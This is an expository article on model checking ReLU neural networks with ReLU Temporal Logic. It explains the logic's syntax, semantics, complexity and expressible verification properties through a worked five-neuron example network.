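# Model checking ReLU neural networks with a temporal logic over values

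## What is a ReLU network, and what does it mean to model-check one?

Model checking is a branch of computer science that studies algorithms for deciding whether a system has a stated property. Engineers first applied it to hardware and software. *Verifying ReLU Neural Networks from a Model Checking Perspective* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2020) applies it to ReLU networks, a common kind of artificial neural network, and introduces a specification language for them called ReLU Temporal Logic (ReTL). The paper takes some of its vocabulary from machine learning and some from mathematical logic.

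### The network

A neural network is a function from vectors to vectors, computed in layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum z. In a ReLU network, the activation function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which changes negative sums to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

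Very small networks of this kind already compute familiar functions. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives one with three hidden neurons that returns the larger of its two inputs:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms add up to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger. In a companion example, Bollig changes the weights to arbitrary decimals, and it is no longer clear what the network computes, as is the case with trained networks.

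Liu and colleagues describe a network with ℓ layers after the input by weight matrices M₀, …, Mℓ₋₁ and bias vectors b₀, …, bℓ₋₁. An input vector v₀ gives rise to a series of vectors:

- vₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Mₜvₜ + bₜ) for every hidden layer, with ReLU acting on each entry separately;
- vℓ = Mℓ₋₁vℓ₋₁ + bℓ₋₁ for the output layer, which has no ReLU.

Each output entry of a classifier stands for a class, and the classifier picks the class with the largest entry. Many classifiers finish with softmax, which turns the outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1. Softmax never changes which entry is largest, so Liu and colleagues leave it out of their logic to keep everything piecewise linear.

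The paper's appendix lists six small networks with all their parameters. One of them, INT 1, has two inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs, so it is small enough to work through by hand. We use it as the running example from here on. The table gives its weights and the calculation at the input (0, 0).

| Hidden neuron | Sum z | z at (0, 0) | max(0, z) | Weight into output 1 | Weight into output 2 |
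|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6x₁ − 7x₂ − 10 | −10 | 0 | 5 | −7 |
| 2 | −7x₁ + x₂ − 3 | −3 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| 3 | 7x₁ + 5x₂ + 4 | 4 | 4 | −8 | −4 |
| 4 | −7x₁ + x₂ + 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| 5 | 9x₁ − 6x₂ + 1 | 1 | 1 | −8 | −5 |

The output biases are −10 and −1. So at the origin the hidden values are (0, 0, 4, 6, 1), and the outputs are

y₁ = −8·4 + 4·6 − 8·1 − 10 = −26

y₂ = −4·4 − 1·6 − 5·1 − 1 = −28

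Class 1 wins by 2. (Conventions for the last layer differ. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, applies an activation at the output nodes as well, and under that convention both outputs here would become 0 and the classes would tie.)

### Why the function is linear in pieces

At the origin neurons 1 and 2 are off and neurons 3, 4 and 5 are on. The record of which hidden neurons have positive input is the activation pattern, here (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). While the pattern stays the same, neurons 1 and 2 contribute nothing and the other three pass their sums straight on. Substituting those sums into the outputs and collecting terms gives

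y₁ = −156x₁ + 12x₂ − 26

y₂ = −66x₁ + 9x₂ − 28

y₁ − y₂ = −90x₁ + 3x₂ + 2

These formulas no longer contain a max, and they are exact at every input where the sums of neurons 1 and 2 are at most 0 and those of neurons 3, 4 and 5 are above 0. Each condition is a linear inequality in x₁ and x₂, so together they define a convex region of the plane with straight edges.

The same thing happens in networks of any depth. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write the pattern of each layer as a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. With the pattern fixed, applying ReLU means multiplying by that matrix. The network is then a chain of affine maps (each a matrix product plus a constant vector), which is itself a single affine map. The sums entering later hidden layers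 are also affine functions of the input, so the conditions an input must meet to produce the pattern are linear at every layer. Every input has exactly one pattern, so the pieces cover the input space without overlap.

Five neurons could have 2⁵ = 32 patterns, but the network in our running example has only 15, because five straight lines, two of them parallel, cut the plane into 15 pieces. Larger networks can have many more pieces, and the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the number may grow exponentially with depth. Published counts should be compared with care, since they may use different definitions of a "linear region". Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use, some based on patterns and some on the function alone. These can give different counts because neighbouring patterns can happen to give the same affine function.

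### Model, specification, verdict

A model checker takes a model of a system and a specification, which is a property written in a formal language. It returns a verdict on whether the model satisfies the property and, if it doesn't, a counterexample, which is a concrete case that violates the property. Engineers value the counterexample at least as much as the verdict because it helps them locate the fault. Liu and colleagues say the model could be either a trained network with fixed weights or the learning algorithm that produced it. They consider the learning algorithm much harder to check, and their logic is about the trained network.

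What to put in the specification is less obvious. Bollig points out that nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the pictures that show a dog, and that anyone who could would have little need for the network. But other requirements can be stated precisely. For example, small changes to an image should not change its class, and two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature should get the same decision.

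A tester instead runs the network on chosen inputs and checks the results, which takes little compute and works on very large networks. Suppose the requirement is that inputs near the origin receive class 1. The origin passes, and so do (−0.03, 0), (0, 0.03) and (0, −0.03). At (0.03, 0), however, the difference y₁ − y₂ is −2.7 + 2 = −0.7, so the network chooses class 2, which proves that the requirement does not hold. A tester who stopped after the first four inputs would have missed this, because however many tests pass, an untried input could still fail.

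Verification covers every input in a region at once, even when there are infinitely many. For example, all inputs whose coordinates both lie between −0.01 and 0.01 share the activation pattern of the origin. In that square, y₁ − y₂ is at least 2 − 0.9 − 0.03 = 1.07, so the network assigns class 1 to every input. This proof applies to the function over exact real numbers, whereas a computer running the network rounds its numbers.

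Classical model checkers explore the states of a finite system, which is impossible for a network whose inputs range over a continuous space. Model checking is still possible because a ReLU network has finitely many activation patterns, and within each pattern a question about the network becomes a question about linear inequalities.

### Temporal logic, and why true and false are not enough

The specifications in classical model checking usually come from a temporal logic, a logic for sequences of moments. The best-known one is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced into computer science in 1977. Its basic facts are Boolean variables, such as "the light is red", which are each true or false at each moment. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has two basic temporal operators. Xφ ("next") is true now if φ is true at the following moment. φUψ ("until") is true now if ψ is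 true at this or some later moment and φ is true at every moment before that. Fφ ("eventually") abbreviates "true until φ", and Gφ ("always") abbreviates "not eventually not φ". For example, G(red → F green) means that every red light is eventually followed by a green one.

A network also computes in steps, one layer after another, so a temporal logic seems like a natural fit. But Liu and colleagues call Boolean variables too coarse for the way data moves through a network. For example, if each hidden neuron in the running network has a Boolean variable that is true when the neuron is on, the inputs (0, 0) and (0.03, 0) have the same description, (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), even though the first belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2. These variables don't record the numerical values that separate the two inputs. Adding a variable for "output 1 is larger than output 2" would distinguish the classes,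 but it wouldn't record the margin or how the outputs depend on the input. ReTL keeps the temporal operators, uses the layer index as time, and replaces LTL's Boolean variables with comparisons between vectors.

If the arithmetic added to a logic is too rich, deciding whether a formula is true requires an extreme amount of computation or becomes impossible, so the choice of operations matters a good deal.

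### Linear real arithmetic

The arithmetic that suits ReLU networks is linear real arithmetic. Its variables range over the real numbers. In Bollig's definition a term is a sum of rational constants and of variables multiplied by rational constants, and a formula combines comparisons t₁ ≤ t₂ between terms using "not", "or" and the quantifier ∃ ("there exists"). The other comparisons, "and", "implies" and the quantifier ∀ ("for all") are abbreviations. So 3x + 2y ≤ 5 belongs to the language and x·y ≤ 5 does not. A formula in which every variable falls under a quantifier is a sentence, and a sentence is simply true or false. For example,

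∀x ∀y (x < y → ∃z (x < z ∧ z < y))

is true, since between any two different real numbers there is a third. Without the condition x < y the sentence is false, because nothing lies above 1 and below 0.

An algorithm can decide whether any given sentence of this language is true. Bollig proves this by writing real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and translating each formula into an automaton that reads those strings.

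A ReLU network fits into this language without remainder. The equation y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

(z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ y = z)

and each sum z is a linear expression, because the weights are known numbers. One such formula per neuron describes the whole network, and Wurm notes that the size of the description grows only linearly with the size of the network. It does depend on the weights being known. If the weights themselves are variables, every neuron multiplies two unknowns, and the question is no longer one of linear arithmetic.

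### Quantifier blocks

How hard a sentence is to decide depends mainly on how its quantifiers alternate. Any sentence can be rewritten with all its quantifiers in front. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind form a block, so ∃x₁ ∃x₂ is one block and ∀x ∃y is two. A formula is Σ1 if it has a single block of "there exists" and Π1 if it has a single block of "for all". A Σ2 formula has a block of "there exists" followed by a block of "for all", and a Π2 formula has them in the opposite order. Here is one of each for the running network N, where the unit square is the set of inputs with both coordinates between 0 and 1.

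- Σ1: ∃x (x is in the unit square ∧ y₂ > y₁). Some input in the square gets class 2. This is true, and (0.03, 0) is a witness, a vector that shows an existential formula to be true.
- Π1: ∀x (x is in the unit square → y₁ < 20). This is true with a lot of room, as y₁ never rises above −24 on the square.
- Σ2: ∃c ∀x (x is in the unit square → y₁ ≤ c). A single bound c works for the whole square. This is true, for instance with c = −24.
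- Π2: ∀y ∃x (N(x) = y). Every pair of real numbers is the output for some input, a property that mathematicians call surjectivity. This is false. All weights into output 2 are negative and its bias is −1, so y₂ is at most −1 everywhere, and the pair (0, 0) is a counterexample.

The order of the quantifier blocks matters. The formula ∀x ∃z (x < z) is true because every number has a larger one, while ∃z ∀x (x < z) is false because it would require a number larger than all numbers.

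The classes are cumulative, so Σ2 and Π2 both contain everything in Σ1 and Π1. Negating a Σ2 formula gives a Π2 formula, and vice versa, because denying "for all x, φ" amounts to asserting "there is an x for which φ fails". A procedure for Π2 formulas therefore also works for Σ2 formulas if we negate the formula first and reverse the answer. A counterexample to the negated formula is then a witness for the original one. Some authors count alternations instead of blocks, which gives a number one lower. Liu and colleagues refer to alternations in their introduction but count blocks in their formal definition.

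### Complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts decision problems by the time or memory that an algorithm needs in the worst case, as a function of the size of the input. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of that size. The classes that matter for ReTL, from the smallest up, are these:

- P: problems that an algorithm solves in polynomial time. Finding out whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution is one.
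- NP: problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given Boolean formula.
- coNP: problems where every "no" has such a certificate. NP and coNP both contain P, and as far as anyone knows neither contains the other.
- Σ2ᴾ and Π2ᴾ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy: problems of the form "is there a short u such that for every short v a quick check succeeds?", and the same with the two quantifiers swapped. Each contains both NP and coNP.
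- PSPACE: problems that an algorithm solves with polynomial memory, however long it takes. It contains every level of the hierarchy.
- EXPSPACE: problems that an algorithm solves with exponential memory.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE. Nobody has proved that any two of the classes from P up to PSPACE differ, although most researchers believe they all do.

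The names Σ2 and Σ2ᴾ are alike because the formulas and the complexity class are related. Sontag proved in *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985) that, for each fixed k, deciding sentences of linear real arithmetic with k quantifier blocks is complete for level k of the hierarchy. Liu and colleagues, who measure size by the number of hidden neurons, claim only an EXPSPACE upper bound for Σ2 and Π2 formulas of ReTL.

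## What do formulas of ReLU Temporal Logic say?

ReTL has two kinds of expression, terms and formulas. A term stands for a vector, such as an input or the values of a hidden layer. A formula is a statement about terms that is true or false relative to a network, a position and an evaluation. The position i is the index of a layer, and the evaluation assigns a vector to every variable. A formula about a whole network is evaluated at position 0, where the input enters.

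### Terms

Liu and colleagues allow six forms of term.

| Term | Value at position i |
|---|---|
| v (a constant) | the vector v |
| x (a variable) | the vector that the evaluation assigns to x |
| ○ᵏt | the value of t after k layers of the network, starting from position i |
| t[j] | the j-th entry of t |
| Mt | the constant matrix M times the value of t |
| t₁ + t₂ | the sum of the two values |

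ReTL treats an entry t[j], which is a number, as a vector of length 1. M must consist of constants, so no term multiplies one variable by another and the arithmetic stays linear. Matrices can also express subtraction. For example, the term (1 −1)○²x is the running network's first output minus its second.

Only the next-layer operator ○ refers to the network. For a network with ℓ layers, the value of ○ᵏt at position i comes from a recursion on k, in which u stands for the value of ○ᵏ⁻¹t at the same position:

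- If k = 0, the value is that of t.
- If k > 0 and i + k < ℓ, the value is ReLU(Mᵢ₊ₖ₋₁u + bᵢ₊ₖ₋₁).
- If k > 0 and i + k = ℓ, the layer is the output layer and the value is Mℓ₋₁u + bℓ₋₁, without ReLU.
- If i + k > ℓ, no layer is left and the term is undefined.

The network in the running example has ℓ = 2. If x is (0, 0), then at position 0 the term ○x has the value (0, 0, 4, 6, 1), ○²x has the value (−26, −28), and ○³x is undefined. The index applies last, so ○²x[1] means (○²x)[1], which is −26.

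○² is not shorthand for two circles in a row. Both circles in ○(○x) refer to position 0, so both apply the first layer. On the running network, ○(○x) has no value because the inner circle produces five values and the first layer accepts only two. If a network's first layer has as many inputs as outputs, ○(○x) is the result of applying that layer twice.

### Formulas

The simplest formulas are ⊤ (always true), ⊥ (always false) and comparisons t₁ ∼ t₂ between terms of equal length, where ∼ is one of >, ≥, =, ≠, < and ≤. Larger formulas use ¬, ∧, ∨ and →, the temporal operators X and U, and the quantifiers ∃x ∈ Rⁿ and ∀x ∈ Rⁿ, which range over all real vectors with n entries. F and G are abbreviations, as in LTL.

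A comparison between vectors must hold in every entry, except for ≠, which needs only one entry to differ. So ¬(○x > 0) is weaker than ○x ≤ 0. For example, at the origin on the running network, ○x > 0 is false because the first two hidden values are 0, and ○x ≤ 0 is also false because the other three are positive.

The Boolean connectives have their usual meaning, and the remaining clauses are these:

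- ∃x ∈ Rⁿ.φ holds at i if φ holds at i for at least one choice of the vector x, and ∀x ∈ Rⁿ.φ holds if φ does so for every choice.
- Xφ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φUψ holds at i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i to j − 1.

A formula φ is closed if quantifiers bind all its variables. Whether φ holds then does not depend on the evaluation, and the network N satisfies φ, written N ⊨ φ, if φ holds at position 0.

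As an illustration, Liu and colleagues give a formula for the requirement that every input whose second feature exceeds 5 belongs to the first class. For two classes it reads

∀x ∈ R².(x[2] > 5 → ○²x[1] > ○²x[2])

To evaluate it, consider one vector at a time. If x is (0, 0), the condition x[2] > 5 fails and the implication holds automatically. If x is (0, 6), the condition is met. The hidden values ○x are (0, 3, 34, 12, 0), and the outputs are

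○²x[1] = 4·3 − 8·34 + 4·12 − 10 = −222

○²x[2] = −3·3 − 4·34 − 1·12 − 1 = −158

The second output is larger, so the implication fails for this x. The universal formula is therefore false on the running network, with (0, 6) as a counterexample.

### Why softmax can go

The definition of ○ leaves out softmax. For outputs y, softmax gives class i the value exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ). All classes share the denominator and the exponential function is increasing, so softmax(y)[i] > softmax(y)[j] holds exactly when y[i] > y[j], and likewise for the other comparisons. Optimisation models for finding adversarial inputs use the same fact. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* explains that these models can drop the final softmax layer and compare its inputs instead, and the search will still find a perturbation that changes the class if there is one.

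The argument covers comparisons between two outputs for the same input. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, compares the scores of the true class and another class on a single perturbed input. The argument does not cover comparisons between different inputs, because their softmax denominators differ. In the running network, moving from (0, 0) to (0.005, 0.1) raises the first output from −26 to −25.58, but the second output rises more, so the softmax value of class 1 falls from about 0.881 to about 0.864.

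Comparisons with a constant also change meaning. The formula ○²x[1] < 20 restricts a raw score, whereas the softmax value is below 20 for every input. A requirement such as "class 1 has a softmax value above 0.9" is still linear with two classes, since it means y₁ − y₂ > ln 9 ≈ 2.2. With three or more classes, it involves a sum of exponentials, which ReTL cannot express.

### X changes the layer and leaves the vector alone

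The evaluation assigns one vector to each variable, and neither X nor U changes that assignment. X only moves the position, which determines the layer that ○ applies. A formula without ○, such as x[1] ≥ 1, therefore has the same truth value at every position.

The operator X moves evaluation to the next layer without passing the input through the current one. In the running network, X(○y[1] ≥ 0) is evaluated at position 1, where ○ applies the output layer, so y must have five entries. The formula holds if the output layer maps y to a vector whose first entry is at least 0, and y need not come from an input. The formula ○²x[1] ≥ 0 does follow an input, since x has two entries and passes through both layers.

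With the second output, the two readings lead to different verdicts:

- ∃y ∈ R⁵.X(○y[2] ≥ 0) is true. For y = (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the second output is 7 − 1 = 6.
- ∃x ∈ R².○²x[2] ≥ 0 is false, because the second output is at most −1 for every input.

The witness in the first case has a negative entry, which a hidden layer with ReLU never produces. To tie y to an input, one has to add an equation:

∃x ∈ R².∃y ∈ R⁵.(y = ○x ∧ X(○y[2] ≥ 0))

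Now y is the hidden vector of x, and the formula is equivalent to the statement about ○²x and false as well.

Unlike ReTL, the logic in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2022) has data variables whose values change from one moment to the next, and ○x stands for the next value of x. The formula x = 0 ∧ ((○x = x + 1) U x = 42) describes a counter that climbs from 0 to 42. Quantified variables in this logic stay fixed, so they have no next value and the grammar forbids ○ in front of them. ReTL has only fixed variables, but it can put ○ in front of them because its ○ means "apply this layer". Since people read both ○ and X as "next", *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (2023) calls the operator on variables "next" and the operator on formulas "tomorrow".

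### Invariants over the hidden layers

Suppose a specification should limit the values in every hidden layer. An LTL user would probably write G(○x ≤ c). In ReTL this formula applies each layer directly to the input x, so from position 1 onwards it is about vectors that the network never computes in that way. The correct version stays at position 0 and lists the layers:

○x ≤ c₁ ∧ ○²x ≤ c₂ ∧ … ∧ ○ℓ⁻¹x ≤ cℓ₋₁

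Each bound is a constant vector as long as its layer is wide. The running network has a single hidden layer, so one comparison is enough:

∀x ∈ R².(x ∈ [0, 1]² → ○x ≤ (0, 0, 16, 7, 10))

This is true. Each of the five sums is linear in x, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the square. The maxima are −4, −2, 16, 7 and 10, and ReLU turns the two negative ones into 0. The formula therefore also implies that neurons 1 and 2 are off throughout the square. For a network with 50 layers, the same kind of invariant would need 49 comparisons.

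G does have a use here if all layers have the same width n. Let S be a region given by linear inequalities. The formula

∀y ∈ Rⁿ.(y ∈ S → G(○y ∈ S))

states that every layer, taken separately, maps S into S. If it holds, then an input in S produces only vectors in S, layer after layer, and the formula is equally short for any depth. The converse fails, however. A layer might map some vector in S to a point outside it, and this would do no harm if the earlier layers never produce that vector.

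### Until and layers of different widths

The condition of equal widths is a serious one. Liu and colleagues warn about type mismatches and give this example, where v is a constant vector:

∃x ∈ Rⁿ.(x > ○v) U (x > 1)

Consider a network with widths 3, 3, 2 and 2, and let v and x have three entries. At position 0, ○v has three entries and the comparison with x makes sense. At position 1, the next layer turns v into a vector of length 2, which has no entrywise comparison with x. (Types aside, the example is trivial. Its right-hand side contains no ○ and so has the same truth value everywhere, which makes the whole until formula equivalent to x > 1.)

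On the running network, F(○x[1] > 0) already fails, because x would need two entries at position 0 and five at position 1, and no quantified x can have both lengths. The same problem affects all six small networks in the paper's appendix, which have widths 2, 5 and 2.

The grammar checks that the two sides of a comparison have equal length, but when ○ appears inside U, that length depends on the position and the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard query language for verifiers that avoids this difficulty. Each query declares a separate variable, with its shape, for every input, output or hidden layer it mentions, and a type system checks that every index fits. Assertions contain no quantifiers or temporal operators, so a variable's shape never changes within a query.

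### Removing X and U for a fixed network

Once the network is known, a translator can replace every temporal operator and every ○ with explicit arithmetic. Liu and colleagues define it by recursion, with one version Tᵢ for each position:

- Constants and variables stay as they are, and Tᵢ passes through sums, matrix products, comparisons and Boolean connectives.
- Tᵢ(t[j]) multiplies the translation of t by a row vector with a 1 in place j and 0 elsewhere.
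- Tᵢ(○ᵏt) writes out the k layers that follow position i, with the network's weights and biases filled in.
- Tᵢ(Xφ) is Tᵢ₊₁(φ).
- Tᵢ(φUψ) is a disjunction over the positions k at which ψ might hold, each combined with the requirement that φ holds at the positions from i to k − 1.

Applied to the earlier example, the translator first moves one position forward and then writes out the output layer:

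T₀(X(○y[2] ≥ 0)) = T₁(○y[2] ≥ 0) = (−7y[1] − 3y[2] − 4y[3] − y[4] − 5y[5] − 1 ≥ 0)

The result is a linear inequality in five unknowns. The translation of ○²x[2] ≥ 0 has the same outer form, with ReLU(M₀x + b₀) in place of y.

With three positions, an until formula becomes

T₀(φUψ) = T₀(ψ) ∨ (T₀(φ) ∧ T₁(ψ)) ∨ (T₀(φ) ∧ T₁(φ) ∧ T₂(ψ))

The same formula in terms of X is ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Xψ))), so X alone is enough when the number of layers is known and the types fit. According to the paper, the translation is polynomial in the sizes of the network and the formula, and linear if U does not occur. The polynomial bound requires storing repeated parts only once, because U formulas nested on the left can grow exponentially with the depth of nesting when written out in full.

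The printed definitions are inconsistent about where the positions end. Positions are meant to be smaller than ℓ, but the semantic clause for X and the translator's rule for U both allow positions up to ℓ + 1. Since the translator requires i + k ≤ ℓ for every ○ᵏ, it would reject every until formula that contains ○ if the rules were read literally. This looks like an indexing error that is easy to fix. The last position should be ℓ − 1, where ○ can still apply the output layer, and Xφ should be false there. Temporal logics for finite sequences already have such an operator, which *LeanLTL* (2025) lists as "strong next", alongside a "weak next" that is true at the end.

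The translator works on the quantifier-free part of a formula, so the quantifiers must first be moved to the front. They can move past X safely because variables keep their values, but moving them past U or G may change the meaning. In a network with equal widths, G(∃y ∈ Rⁿ.○y[1] > 0) allows a different y for each layer, while ∃y ∈ Rⁿ.G(○y[1] > 0) requires one y that works for all layers. Unfolding the temporal operator first and giving each position its own copy of y avoids this problem. It adds variables but no new alternation of quantifiers.

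### What the temporal operators add

For a given feed-forward network, X and U add no expressive power over linear real arithmetic, because every formula that uses them has an equivalent there with the network's weights written in. First-order languages for querying networks do not use temporal operators. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) takes first-order logic over the reals, with a function symbol f for the network, as the natural benchmark for queries that treat the network as a black box. A ReTL formula whose only reference to the network is ○ℓ at position 0 is a query of this type, restricted to linear arithmetic. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box queries with a white-box language that treats the network as a weighted graph and can form sums over its weights. It proves that the white-box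 language can express all linear black-box queries on networks with piecewise linear activations and a fixed number of hidden layers.

X does make a difference when one formula is used for several networks. If no input ever activates a particular hidden neuron in a two-layer network, changing that neuron's outgoing weights leaves ○x and ○²x the same for every x. Every formula without X and U therefore keeps its truth value. The truth value of a formula such as X(○y[1] ≥ 0) can change, because y may have a positive value in that neuron's place. X thus lets a formula describe a single layer without naming its weights. This may not be useful, since the change doesn't affect what the network computes.

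Liu and colleagues consider logical formulas more intuitive and succinct for the people who carry out verification, and less error-prone than writing the equations and inequalities directly. A logic also connects the subject to established problems such as synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from its specification. These arguments support a formal language with ○ and quantifiers, but they don't by themselves support including X and U. None of the specifications in the paper's experiments contains a temporal operator.

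The paper gives three reasons for keeping U. The authors want ReTL to include the syntax of LTL, where until is the central operator. U does no harm on a network without loops, because X can replace it when the types agree. And the authors expect to need U for recurrent networks, which feed values back into themselves. The first reason concerns only syntax, since a comparison such as x[1] > 0 can take the place of a Boolean variable but, unlike "the light is red", cannot change from one position to the next. The third reason is more substantial. *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a later logic in which x stands for a different vector at each time step, so "until" relates values that change.

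## Which properties of a network can be expressed?

Even without its temporal operators, ReTL can express most properties in the verification literature. Liu and colleagues list four of these: local robustness, reachability, interval bounds and Lipschitz bounds. The table below adds three more and orders all seven by quantifier prefix, which largely determines how hard they are to check. P and Q are sets defined by linear inequalities, and a, b, ε and L are known numbers.

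| Property | Class | Formula for a two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Output reachability | Σ1 | ∃x.(x ∈ P ∧ ○²x ∈ Q) |
| Interval bound | Π1 | ∀x.(x ∈ P → a ≤ ○²x[1] ≤ b) |
| Local robustness at p, for class 1 | Π1 | ∀x.(‖x − p‖ < ε → ○²x[2] ≤ ○²x[1]) |
| Injectivity | Π1 | ∀x ∀x′.(○²x = ○²x′ → x = x′) |
| Lipschitz bound L | Π1 | ∀x ∀x′.(‖○²x − ○²x′‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖) |
| Surjectivity | Π2 | ∀y ∃x.(○²x = y) |
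| Common output bound | Σ2 | ∃c ∀x.(x ∈ P → ○²x[1] ≤ c) |

### One block of quantifiers

Output reachability is the basic existential property. P is a set of inputs, Q is usually a set of outputs that should never occur, and a witness is an input that produces one. Liu and colleagues use a formula of this type to look for what they call adversarial examples:

∃x ∈ R².(x[1] < 5 ∧ ○²x[1] = ○²x[2])

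On the running network, (1/45, 0) is a witness because both outputs are about −29.47 there. The name is unusual, since most authors call an input adversarial if it lies close to a correctly classified input and receives a different class, whereas this formula requires only a tie. The two are related because the outputs change continuously, so a path from class 1 to class 2 must pass through a tie.

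An interval bound is the negation of a reachability statement, because the outputs stay between a and b exactly when no input in P produces an output outside that range. On the unit square, the first output of the running network ranges from −178, at (1, 0), to −24, at (0, 1/6). The formula is therefore true for a = −178 and b = −24, and tightening either bound makes it false. A formula with fixed a and b only tests those bounds, so to find the tightest ones, a user has to search over a and b or leave them as free variables and ask for all values that make the formula true.

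The paper expresses local robustness as a disjunction, so the expected class doesn't have to be chosen in advance. Either class 1 scores at least as high as class 2 everywhere in the ball of radius ε around p, or class 2 scores at least as high as class 1 everywhere in it. Each half has its own universally quantified vector, so the whole formula is still Π1, and a counterexample consists of two vectors, one violating each half. For p = (0, 0) and ε = 0.03, one counterexample is the pair (0.025, 0), where class 2 scores higher, and (0, 0), where class 1 does.

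Near the origin, y₁ − y₂ = −90x₁ + 3x₂ + 2. If neither coordinate may change by more than ε, this difference is smallest at (ε, −ε), where it equals 2 − 93ε. Class 1 therefore wins throughout this region if ε is less than 2/93, about 0.0215. At ε = 2/93 the two classes tie at that point, so the result depends on how ties are treated. The paper's formula accepts them. Bollig compares the full set of winning classes at both inputs, so a tie counts as a change.

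Injectivity, Lipschitz bounds and fairness each compare two inputs. ReTL can easily express these properties because a formula can apply ○² to any number of variables. The network in the running example is not injective, since the inputs (2, 4) and (2.25, 3.65) both produce the output (−314, −153). Both inputs activate only the third hidden neuron and give it the value 38.

For fairness, Bollig requires that two inputs receive the same class if they agree on all non-sensitive features. If the second feature were sensitive for the network in the running example, (0.025, 0) and (0.025, 0.1) would be a counterexample, since the first gets class 2 and the second class 1.

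A Lipschitz bound L limits how fast the outputs can change: they may move at most L times as far as the inputs. In the L∞ norm, also called the max norm, the length of a vector is its largest entry in absolute value. Write u for the difference of the outputs and w for the difference of the inputs. The bound then becomes, for both values of i,

u[i] ≤ Lw[1] ∨ u[i] ≤ −Lw[1] ∨ u[i] ≤ Lw[2] ∨ u[i] ≤ −Lw[2]

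The formula doesn't need to treat negative values of u[i] separately because the quantifiers also cover the pair with x and x′ swapped. On the running network, the formula is true for L = 184 and false for any smaller L. The steepest piece, where y₁ = −128x₁ + 56x₂ − 6, contains the point (−1, −2). Moving from that point to (−1.1, −1.9) changes each input by 0.1 and raises y₁ from 10 to 28.4.

The L1 norm, or Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute values and can also be expressed with linear constraints. Bollig introduces an extra variable for each absolute value and requires their sum to be at most ε. These variables are bound by "exists", but the quantifier is in the "if" part of an implication, so it becomes "for all" when moved to the front and the formula stays in Π1.

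L has to be a known number, since L·w[1] would otherwise multiply two variables. ReTL therefore cannot directly express "there is some L that works". This limitation matters little, because such an L exists for every ReLU network. The network has finitely many linear pieces, so there is a limit to how steep it can be.

### Two blocks of quantifiers

Surjectivity needs both quantifiers because the input may depend on the output that one wants to reach. Another natural property of this form concerns people whom a network refuses a loan. One might require that every refused applicant can obtain the loan through some permitted change, such as a smaller amount:

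∀x.(x is refused → ∃x′.(x′ is a permitted change of x ∧ x′ is accepted))

This is a Π2 formula as long as linear inequalities describe the permitted changes.

The common output bound reverses the order of the quantifiers, so a single c has to work for all inputs. If P is a bounded box with its edges included, the formula is true for every ReLU network, because a continuous function on such a box has a maximum. The formula becomes informative when P is unbounded. Over the whole plane, the second output of the running network never exceeds −1, so it has a common bound. The first output has no common bound, because at inputs (−t, 0) with t ≥ 1 it equals 56t + 2, which grows without limit.

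Swapping the quantifiers gives ∀x ∃c.(x ∈ P → ○²x[1] ≤ c), which no longer expresses boundedness. This formula is true for every network, since c can be the output itself. The paper's boundedness experiment uses it.

Explanations of individual decisions can also involve two blocks. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would alter the result. Grohe and Steegmans write it for a network with one output F, an input a and a distance d:

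F(x) > 0.9 ∧ ∀y.(F(y) > 0.9 → d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a))

For a given x this is a Π1 statement, and the claim that such an x exists is Σ2. But no x satisfies the formula as written if F(a) is 0.9 or less, because F is continuous, so any point where F exceeds 0.9 has another point slightly closer to a where F still exceeds 0.9. Replacing > with ≥ fixes this. On the running network, the closest input to the origin in the max norm at which class 2 ties is (2/93, −2/93).

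### Why every definable set is a finite union of polyhedra

Leave some variables of a formula free and fix the network. The formula then defines a set, namely the values of those variables that make it true. However many quantifiers the formula has, this set is always a finite union of polyhedra. A polyhedron here is the set of solutions of finitely many linear inequalities, some of which may be strict. The reason is that each building block of a formula preserves this form:

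- With a fixed activation pattern, a comparison is a linear inequality. There are finitely many patterns, so a formula without quantifiers defines a finite union of polyhedra.
- "Or" takes the union of two such sets, "and" intersects them, and "not" takes the complement. The result is again a finite union.
- "There exists x" removes a coordinate. In a system of linear inequalities, each one that contains x gives either a lower or an upper bound on x. A suitable x exists exactly when every lower bound is compatible with every upper bound, and these conditions are linear inequalities in the other variables.
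- "For all x" is the same as "there is no x for which not".

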